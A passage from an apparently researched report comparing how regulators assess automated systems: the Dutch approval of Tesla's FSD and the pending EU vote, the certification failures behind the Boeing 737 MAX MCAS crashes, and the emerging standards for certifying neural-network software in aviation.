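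The European study most useful for judging the software itself tested FSD on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty and had not trained FSD on them. Each traffic light, crossing, roundabout or similar feature counted as a test, which FSD failed if the safety driver had to take over to keep the drive safe or legal.

FSD passed about 99% of some 233,000 tests, but it failed at 2.5% of traffic lights and 7% of stop signs. There were 2,267 failures in 611 drives, which is nearly four per drive or about one every 10 km, though a single takeover may have counted as two failures, one at a junction and one at its traffic light. Tesla reports no "safety-critical events", but a trained driver was there to step in each time.

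FSD's clean record was achieved with a driver supervising the software, and on demanding city routes in 2025 the driver regularly had to intervene. This does not make FSD unsafe with a driver.

### What 24 million kilometres can show

By the time of RDW's June statement, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km since the approval "without any relevant incidents". The 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of one relevant incident per 8 million km.

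That bound is far too loose to be much use for estimating the risk of death. American drivers have about one fatality per 148 million km, so a system 18 times as deadly would have a 5% chance of driving 24 million km without a death. An equally deadly system would have about an 85% chance. Dutch roads are safer than American ones, so a useful test there would have to be even longer.

The record could provide more evidence about less severe crashes. Human-driven Teslas in Europe have an airbag crash about once every 5.6 million km, or about four every 24 million km. If the Dutch cars had none while FSD was on, a system no better than those drivers would have had only about a 2% chance of doing so well.

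However, RDW does not define "relevant incident", and the term probably does not cover every collision. At FSD's North American crash rates, cars driving 24 million km would have about twelve collisions, including minor ones, or perhaps seven after allowing for safer European roads. Even a perfect driver is sometimes hit from behind, so either the Dutch cars were remarkably lucky or RDW left some crashes out.

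It would be sensible to leave out crashes that another car caused, but leaving out a crash because the supervising driver should have prevented it would remove the cases that show whether supervision works. RDW could clarify which crashes are left out by publishing its definition and the number of crashes of each kind. It has at least made Tesla report monthly instead of annually, and says it can investigate further or impose measures if the data shows a problem.

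### American investigations and American software

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels organisation that campaigns for road safety, wrote to governments in June 2026 to oppose quick acceptance of the Dutch approval. It cited two open US federal investigations of FSD, one into cars running red lights and the other into the system's failure to warn drivers. In another June statement, ETSC said Tesla had just settled a case over a woman who died in 2023 after a car using FSD struck her.

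*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two American crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance switched on were stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla had redacted the reasons from its reports.

RDW had already answered this kind of objection in April by stating that American and European cars run different software, and that the two versions of FSD are "NOT comparable". This is a fair reason not to assume that an American fault exists in Europe, but it equally weakens the favourable American evidence, including the 1.9 billion miles on which Tesla bases its crash rates. An assessment of the European version that counts those miles should also count the running of red lights.

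RDW can partly avoid the problem because it says its own comparison used test cars driven in Europe. But even 1.8 million km without a crash would rule out only crash rates above one per 600,000 km, which is about nine times the airbag-crash rate of human-driven Teslas in Europe. RDW's finding of equivalence must therefore rest mainly on near misses, test drives and its judgement of the driver monitoring, unless it also gave weight to the American data.

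Europe also has less capacity than the United States to learn from crashes. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) notes that the EU has no counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators worked out what Uber's car had detected before it killed Elaine Herzberg.

### A confidential file

Outsiders cannot check most of RDW's reasoning. RDW says it is as open as the law allows but cannot always disclose details, because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information during type approval. This confidentiality is normal for type approval, and it matters less when a component has to pass a published test, because outsiders then know what a pass means. For FSD, RDW devised much of the assessment itself, and the approval file would be the only full account of it.

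The secrecy also makes it harder to answer doubts about Tesla's conduct. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Reuters review of self-published safety figures that Tesla had shown to Swedish and Dutch regulators. Researchers called the figures misleading. In October, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) described further documents obtained by Reuters, in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and balked at a €365,000 bill.

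RDW replies that it checked whether the data was complete, verifiable and accurate, had its own experts review the statistics, and ran its own tests rather than relying on Tesla's word. Tesla's dashboard partly supports this account. It describes a months-long audit with RDW that covered duplicate crash records and whether FSD had been on. Such an audit can find errors in the data but cannot remove the confounders that Tesla admits.

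Another complaint, made in ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, is that the vote on Tesla takes place in a closed committee where outsiders have no formal chance to comment. The paper argues that the vote is in effect a decision about all future assisted driving, because once the EU authorises an exemption, Article 40 of the same regulation requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to start adapting the rules to the new technology. Gouweleeuw and Mostert expect a public discussion with everyone concerned, but only after the approval.

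### Speeding by design

The objection about speed changed the product most. FSD's original margin let a car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, so it could drive at 75 km/h where the limit was 50. According to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*, officials from Nordic countries questioned this margin at a committee meeting on 5 May, along with FSD's safety in winter and a name that could mislead drivers. Sweden later indicated that it might vote against FSD because of how the system handles speed limits.

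Tesla had defended the exemption with a study of 708 randomly chosen moments when a European test car was exceeding the speed limit it had detected. After excluding slow traffic, Tesla found that FSD was going no faster than the median of the surrounding cars in 98% of cases. Tesla argued that the software sometimes misreads a limit, and that driving much more slowly than everyone else is also risky. The study supports the claim that FSD keeps pace with traffic, but it does not show that the traffic was going at a safe or legal speed.

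In early November, RDW approved a cut in FSD's speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin also resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car. Both changes are easy to verify, and governments could ask for them without knowing FSD's crash rate.

### Whether the driver can make up for the missing assessment

Tesla argues in its dashboard that judging FSD only on how well it carries out manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization", because driver monitoring, the driver's training and the driver's ability to take over also contribute to safety. RDW similarly cites the "continuous and strict monitoring" of the driver as the basis for its conclusion that FSD is at least as safe as other systems.

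This is a reasonable way to judge driver assistance. The car and driver travel together, so their combined crash rate determines the risk to other people. A system that makes occasional mistakes could still prevent more crashes than it causes if the driver catches most of the mistakes.

The driver-assistance label makes how well the software drives seem less important than it is. As Tesla itself stresses, the SAE level describes what the maker intends the driver to do, not what the technology can do. A company could therefore offer the same software as assistance or as full automation. If it calls the software assistance, it avoids the separate UN rules for fully automated driving and leaves the driver responsible for mistakes. Regulators then need evidence that ordinary people can supervise the software.

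A rough calculation shows why even a small rate of driver lapses matters in a large fleet. If 40,000 cars each passed ten traffic lights a day with FSD on, and FSD needed help at 2.5% of them, as on Tesla's test routes, drivers would have to step in 10,000 times a day. If they failed to do so one time in a thousand, ten cars a day would make an uncorrected mistake at a traffic light. The true number could be much lower, since the test routes were unusually hard and the software has changed. Most such mistakes would not cause a crash.

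Drivers may also stop paying attention, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* identifies over-reliance as a particular concern. Improving FSD could make this worse, because a driver who has not had to intervene for a month has less reason to expect a mistake.

RDW says cameras and other sensors check whether drivers have their eyes on the road and their hands free to take the wheel. If they don't, the system gives them a series of warnings and eventually locks them out of FSD temporarily. This is stricter than a system that checks only for hands on the wheel. However, a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and a camera has limited ability to detect that.

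Tesla offers three pieces of evidence that drivers stay attentive:

- In about 16,000 lane changes with FSD in Europe, about 92% of drivers made at least one relevant check beforehand, compared with 81% to 91% of people driving manually. But the drivers were in Tesla's engineering cars, and a glance at the car's own screen counted as a check. Tesla says that drives with people who were not trained testers gave consistent results.
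- On North American highways, the monitoring system recorded a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD as without it. Tired drivers may have been less inclined to switch FSD on, so this does not prove that it keeps people alert.
- Only 2.5% of FSD's lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. That is a small share of a very large number. It amounts to about 13 million lane changes in two months, and the third exemption would allow manoeuvres like these in Europe.

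Calling the system "assistance" shifts some responsibility for safety to the driver, and there is less evidence that drivers can handle that responsibility than there is about crashes. RDW's test runs could show that the driver monitoring works as designed, but probably not how owners behave after a year of use. Long-term data from Dutch drivers could show that, especially if RDW published the number of takeovers and warnings as well as crashes.

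### From one country to twenty-seven

An approval under Article 39 is at first provisional and applies only in the country that issued it. Other EU countries may accept it for their own roads without repeating the tests. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* reports that Slovenia did so in September. By 2 December, twelve countries had approved FSD nationally, with Italy among the latest, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. Most of these approvals rely on the Dutch assessment, so they do not independently confirm that FSD is safe.

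The Commission can extend the approval to the whole EU only if the member states support it in a vote of the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. If they reject the proposal, the national approvals, including the Dutch one, lapse after six months.

A government can withhold its vote until it gets a change it wants, whereas RDW, applying Article 39, must approve a system once the maker has proved equivalence. France first said it would oppose FSD in its existing form, and in September it announced its own tests. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened driver monitoring, cut the speed margin and changed the system's name. It also agreed that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

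Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that the French transport minister said on 4 December that France would vote in favour. His ministry also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. The changes addressed officials' specific concerns but did not provide the missing crash rate for FSD in Europe.

As of 5 December 2026, the member states had not voted. The committee heard RDW's case on 5 May but made no decision, and its agenda for 6 October set aside 25 minutes for further discussion (Loupia, *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*, 2026). The next meeting was due on 1 December but was moved twice, and the Commission has confirmed it for 15 December (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026).

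The draft agenda mentions a "possible vote" for the first time. The Commission was preparing a draft decision in early December, but according to a Commission letter reported by Jakobi, everyone involved still thought technical changes were needed to resolve safety concerns. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects approval in December, but the 65% population threshold makes that uncertain. The twelve countries that had approved FSD nationally have about 28.7% of the EU's population, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). France would add about 15 percentage points and Germany about 19, leaving the total slightly short of the threshold. Tesla therefore needs both countries and at least one more, or a wider group of others. The committee could still put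 off the vote until 2027.

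## The Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim function

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could tilt the tailplane to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

MCAS was much simpler than Tesla's or Waymo's driving software. It had no learned component, and engineers had specified what it should do and when. Aviation also had established methods for assessing such a function. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not fully apply these methods, largely because of how Boeing had classified and described MCAS.

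### How an old approval covers a new aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for an airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on the "certification basis", the list of safety rules the design must meet, and on the evidence that will show compliance with each rule. The FAA publishes advisory circulars that describe acceptable ways to show compliance. If the manufacturer proposes something unusual, they can settle the question in an "issue paper". If no rule covers a novel feature, the FAA can write a special condition for it. The manufacturer then carries out analyses and tests, and the FAA, or someone acting for it, decides rule by rule whether the design complies.

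This process has a good record overall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. The FAA set up the review after the second 737 MAX crash, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In June 2012 Boeing applied to amend that certificate to cover the MAX, which had larger engines and many other changes, and the FAA approved the amendment in March 2017. Under the changed-product rule, changed parts, and any parts the change affects, must generally meet current safety rules. The rest of the aircraft can keep the rules under which the FAA approved it. Even a changed part can sometimes follow an older rule, for example if meeting the current one would be impractical or add little safety.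 The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fitting the MAX with a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritise several warnings at once, would be impractical and expensive. Such systems had been common on newly certified designs since 1982.

The rule makes sense for a part that has worked for decades and still does the same job, but it can miss an unchanged part that a new system depends on. The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing had not changed these sensors for the MAX, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the assessment of the changes even though MCAS relied on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

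### How hazard classes set the amount of scrutiny

To assess a function such as MCAS, engineers list the ways it could fail and assign each failure a hazard class according to its effects. They then prepare a system safety assessment to show that serious failures are rare enough. The usual scale is:

| Hazard class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or a slightly smaller safety margin | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
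| Major | Much more work or a much smaller margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew struggling to cope, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Failures in a more severe class require more evidence and usually a more robust design. A minor failure needs no numerical analysis. For a catastrophic failure, engineers have to show that its probability is low and that no single fault can cause it. A function that depends on one sensor would be very hard to justify under that requirement.

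Boeing classified the loss of MCAS as minor and a more serious MCAS failure as hazardous. To meet the limit for a hazardous failure, it multiplied the failure's probability by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. This allowed the system to fail once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 10 million. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not meant for this kind of calculation.

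A fault's severity class also depends on how engineers expect the pilots to respond. If pilots can easily correct a fault, it may be only major or hazardous, but the same fault can be catastrophic if they respond too late.

### A larger role with an old safety assessment

Boeing originally added MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the MAX might not have met the FAA's handling requirements. MCAS moved the tailplane to make the control column feel heavier, as the rules require when a pilot pulls the nose up. A military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of MCAS, which was one reason Boeing's engineers did not consider it new.

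During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tailplane further, because control surfaces have less effect at low speed.

Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which applied only to high speeds. Boeing did not update the assessment when Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that adding low speeds did not require a new assessment because high speed was the critical case.

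A separate analysis of combined failures could have revealed the problem with the sensors. For angle-of-attack (AOA) failures, Boeing examined only what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives false readings. It had already classified that case as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS. But MCAS could push the nose down in response to a single false reading, which should be much more common than two simultaneous failures. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". Boeing nevertheless delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time.

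### The four-second pilot

Boeing relied on the pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds. Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome that much movement. A pilot who took ten seconds could face more than twice as much.

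The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. The three-second reaction time goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot is not expecting a fault. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to react than the guidance assumes, even to events they expected.

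In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records. They found no evidence that the Boeing employees who knew about the result and acted for the FAA had told the agency, although Boeing was not required to share it.

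Boeing also assumed that repeated MCAS activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would bring the aircraft back into balance each time. It did not adequately consider that a faulty sensor that triggered MCAS would also set off other warnings, which could distract the crew from the moving tailplane.

### What Boeing's staff decided for the FAA

The FAA lets employees of approved manufacturers make many of its certification decisions. Most aviation authorities delegate work in a similar way, because manufacturers employ much of the expertise. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers, and had to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

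The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did delegated work said they perceived "undue pressure". The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that delegation does not by itself compromise safety, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

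One reason was the way Boeing presented the function. A main goal of the MAX programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to it without simulator training. In June 2013 Boeing employees recorded a concern that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name internally and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moved the tailplane automatically. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed.

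In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who granted the request learned of the redesign only after the first crash. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing told the committee that it "did not hide MCAS from the FAA" and had repeatedly described it by name as a new system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, which partly supports Boeing's claim. But Boeing had spread the information across several documents and given it to different groups in the agency. The FAA also received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. Its specialists could have heard of MCAS without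 learning which sensor it used or how far it could move the tailplane. The review team believed that if they had known these details, they would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have shown that the tailplane could overpower the pilots' elevator controls.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the tailplane's motor. The crew landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention using the switches.

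The next day, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 7 November the FAA ordered operators to give pilots the procedure for a runaway tailplane, but the order did not mention MCAS.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. A sensor began giving false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

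Indonesian investigators found nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. They described Boeing as the catalyst but thought the crash would not have happened without the other factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). One was the replacement sensor, which an American repair shop had miscalibrated (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). The investigators also cited a lack of proper pilot training (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019). The other factors do not excuse the design, because a certified airliner should be able to survive one bad sensor and a surprised crew.

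### Whether the rules failed or Boeing failed to follow them

The rules themselves may have been at fault. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that if two aircraft of a compliant model could crash in less than five months, "the current regulatory system is fundamentally flawed". The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, and its chairman warned that complying with every rule does not necessarily ensure safety.

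There is also considerable evidence that Boeing and the FAA did not fully comply with existing requirements. The same review found that they applied some available rules and methods to the MAX only partly or not at all. One rule requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use cockpit equipment. The MAX's certificate data listed this rule as covering the whole aircraft, but Boeing did not assess MCAS against it, and nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with the function. Boeing also departed from its own instructions for safe design by relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard.

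The review also suggested that some of the MAX's automatic functions, including MCAS, might legally count as a system for identifying a stall. Under accepted FAA guidance, a single failure should not be able to trigger such a system by mistake, but one false sensor reading could trigger MCAS. The review did not settle the question and asked the FAA to examine it.

The two readings concern different decisions. Boeing and the FAA seem to have followed the rules when they decided that the MAX could use an amended certificate, but the later safety analysis fell short of existing methods. The rules made that shortfall easier, because they let Boeing treat MCAS as a small change and did not clearly require anyone to re-examine the whole aircraft.

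### What Congress changed in 2020

The FAA approved design changes and new pilot training in November 2020, which allowed US airlines to fly the MAX again. In December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems and to analyse design changes comprehensively. It also introduces penalties for supervisors who pressure delegated staff (AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*). The FAA also had to change its delegation programme extensively and update its guidance on how pilots interact with aircraft systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

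The FAA had carried out much of this by March 2025, when it last updated *Certification Reform Efforts*, its account of the changes. Several of them address particular failures in the MAX's certification:

- Manufacturers amending an airliner's certificate must list all new systems and intended changes they know of in a single document at the start.
- Delegated employees can speak freely with FAA officials at any time, and their employers must report and investigate allegations of interference.
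- Independent experts review certification projects and look for new features that could be catastrophic if they failed.
- The pilots who help the FAA decide on training requirements must include airline pilots with different levels of experience.

An expert panel on Boeing's safety culture made 53 recommendations in 2024, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA accepted them all and was still tracking their completion in March 2025. In August 2024 it also finalised a rule that makes safety assessment criteria more consistent across aircraft systems. An advisory group had recommended changes in this area in 2001.

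In March 2025, the FAA told a House committee that the U.S. Congress's 2024 law on the agency had extended several provisions of the 2020 act and added annual training for delegated employees. The FAA's account did not include a rewritten changed-product rule, the first recommendation of the Joint Authorities Technical Review. In July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still listed the FAA's progress on mandated changes as a subject Congress might examine.

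By August 2026 Congress was also considering a bipartisan bill to speed up type certification for electric air taxis and similar aircraft, a process that has historically taken years (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, 2026). Faster certification would leave FAA specialists less time to question a manufacturer's assumptions, though it would not necessarily weaken the 2020 reforms.

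### How better information could have prevented the approval

FAA engineers who knew how MCAS worked could have simulated a false sensor reading, with ordinary airline pilots at the controls and all the resulting alarms sounding, to see what would happen. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that MCAS lacked standard protections, such as comparing several sensors and limiting how far it could move the tailplane.

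The weakest part of the established method was its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, which no research supported. But researchers can measure pilots' reaction times, and testing a few dozen crews in a simulator might have been enough to show that four seconds was too short.

The FAA could also have refused to certify the MAX until Boeing corrected MCAS, because its rules already covered dangerous failures. The agency mainly lacked information and enough experienced staff to use it. A regulator assessing a learned driving system could have the complete software, all the test records and plenty of engineers, and still have no accepted way to estimate how often the system will fail in situations nobody has tested.

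## Pilotless aircraft and learned software in aviation

Driverless cars often reach the road even when nobody knows how to assess them, but aircraft systems with the same problem are usually kept out of service. Under US law, the FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft "performs properly" and meets the safety rules, and the applicant has to supply the evidence for that finding. A manufacturer with an excellent neural network but no accepted way to show that it works well therefore gets no certificate. Such a manufacturer probably won't apply, so there is no count of the safe systems that aviation has lost this way.

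### What DO-178C requires

*DO-178C* is the main document that authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada use to approve airborne software, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). The FAA accepts it as one way of complying with the safety rules, but it is not a law. A manufacturer may propose another way, which the FAA has to agree to.

Engineers first assign the software a level based on the hazard class of the worst failure it could cause. They then write down what the software must do and break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them into code. They record which lines of code implement each requirement and which requirement each line comes from. Reviewers check each stage against the one before.

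Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code, and then measure how much of the code those tests ran, which is called structural coverage. If no test reached a line, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Measuring coverage therefore helps testers find functions that are not in the requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
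|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | As for B, and each condition within a decision must be shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement, and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |

(Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety.) None of these steps measures a failure rate. The reasoning is that a dangerous error is unlikely to remain if people have written down everything a program should do and accounted for every line of its code.

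### A small network that finds runways

A small neural network for detecting runways could take a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels and produce a score for how likely it is that a runway is in view. Each of its 32 units multiplies each of the 4,096 pixel values by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. A final unit combines the 32 results into the score. The network has 131,137 adjustable numbers, which a training program repeatedly changes to fit thousands of labelled images.

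The code that runs this network might be twenty lines long. Engineers can trace each line to a requirement such as "multiply each pixel by its weight", and reviewers can confirm that the line meets it. A single test picture runs every statement and will probably produce both outcomes of every decision, since some totals will be positive and others negative. Each decision contains only one condition, so one picture could be enough for the coverage required at Level A.

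If all the weights were replaced with random numbers, the same picture would still give complete coverage because the code would not have changed, but the network could no longer find a runway. Structural coverage examines only the code, which here just multiplies and adds. A conventional program would have its rules for recognising a runway in the code, but the network has them in its weights.

Tracing fails for the same reason. No single weight corresponds to the requirement to find a runway in low sun, because nearly all the weights affect the response to every picture. A reviewer can check that a weight of 0.031 was copied correctly, but has no basis for saying that it should have been 0.029. Testers could instead try to cover every combination of active and inactive units, but 32 units have about 4.3 billion combinations, and many different pictures produce the same combination.

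Regulators and standards bodies accept this diagnosis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote in a September 2026 conference paper that the behaviour of learned systems may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements" (EASA, 2026). SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is a gap analysis of why engineers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI.

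### Passing at the lower levels

A network can still meet *DO-178C* if its failure would do little harm. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examines the objectives for Level D and concludes that learned software can satisfy them, despite "major incompatibilities" between machine learning and conventional software development. Level D has far fewer objectives than the higher levels and does not require structural coverage.

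*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the argument to Level C with a system that reads airport signs. The system uses two dissimilar networks so that one can expose the other's mistakes. But both may fail on the same hard inputs, such as a sign half covered in snow, as can happen with separately written programs.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown conventional assurance can work up to Level C for selected uses, but that standard verification is insufficient above that level. The paper examines a "safety net" for neural networks in ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system. The safety net is intended to make the design safe even though the network alone cannot be certified.

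A network can pass at Level D without being any better understood than one that fails at Level A, because less depends on it. This gives manufacturers a reason to argue that a failure would be only minor or major. MCAS shows how much can go wrong when that classification is too low.

### Three attempts to supply a method

EASA has published the most. Its *Roadmap 2.0* of May 2023 sorts AI by how much the human does, from Level 0, where the AI only processes information, to Level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are unrelated to those in *DO-178C*. EASA's concept papers develop "learning assurance", which uses evidence about the data, the training and the finished model to make up for the missing link between requirements and code. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA published a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026.

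The concept papers are guidance. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are a set of detailed specifications that also responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the specifications are generic, and a second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply them to each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper does not include the second proposal in its list of recent work on AI.

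The engineering standard comes from a joint committee that SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up in 2019. It will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about hardware for running neural networks, describes the standard's process as W-shaped because it joins two of the V-shaped design-and-checking cycles that engineers already use. In the first V, developers design and validate the model. For the runway network, they would have to show, for example, that the training pictures cover the runways, weather and light in its operating domain. In the second V, they put the model on the aircraft's computer and verify that it behaves as it did in development. *DO-178C* works well for the second V because the code that multiplies the weights is ordinary code.

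The committee has missed its deadlines. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Documents on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

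The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing an assessment method, but does not contain one. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA intends to begin with lower-risk uses and draw on industry standards, so its progress depends partly on the SAE and EUROCAE committee.

| Work | Latest step | Position in early December 2026 |
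|---|---|---|
| EASA concept papers | Proposed Issue 3, June 2026 | Guidance, still developing |
| EASA rules | NPA 2025-07, November 2025 | Proposed; specifications for each area of aviation to follow |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | First version, 2024 | A plan, with no method that applicants can use |

If regulators recognise ARP6983/ED-324 as expected, a manufacturer that follows it will have an accepted way to show compliance. That would be a large step, because each applicant now has to negotiate its own. But an agreed process would not remove the limits of statistical testing. Even if the runway network classified three million varied test pictures without a mistake, it could still misclassify one in a million. A camera taking ten pictures a second takes a million in 28 hours, though a single misclassified picture need not cause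 an accident.

### Garmin's emergency Autoland

The FAA has, however, approved a system that lands an aircraft without a pilot's help. Autoland, made by the cockpit electronics company Garmin, was certified in May 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now carry it, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). If the pilot collapses, a passenger can activate the system with a button, or it can activate itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that both the FAA and EASA approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 Pro in September 2026.

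Autoland could be approved because its software is conventional. Engineers wrote its criteria for choosing an airport, such as the runway's length and distance, and can trace each one to code and test it. The system finds the runway using satellite navigation and a stored database rather than by recognising it in a picture, so it does not have the problem that the small network has.

Autoland's limited use also made approval easier. It is meant for flights on which nobody can land the aircraft, where the alternative is usually a fatal crash. If it worked 90% of the time, to take a hypothetical figure, it would still save most of the people on those flights. On an ordinary flight, the main danger is that it might take over when it should not, but a healthy pilot can switch it off.

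Garmin Autoland's only recorded emergency landing so far happened on 20 December 2025. According to Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The low cabin pressure automatically triggered the system, which chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes (King Air Magazine).

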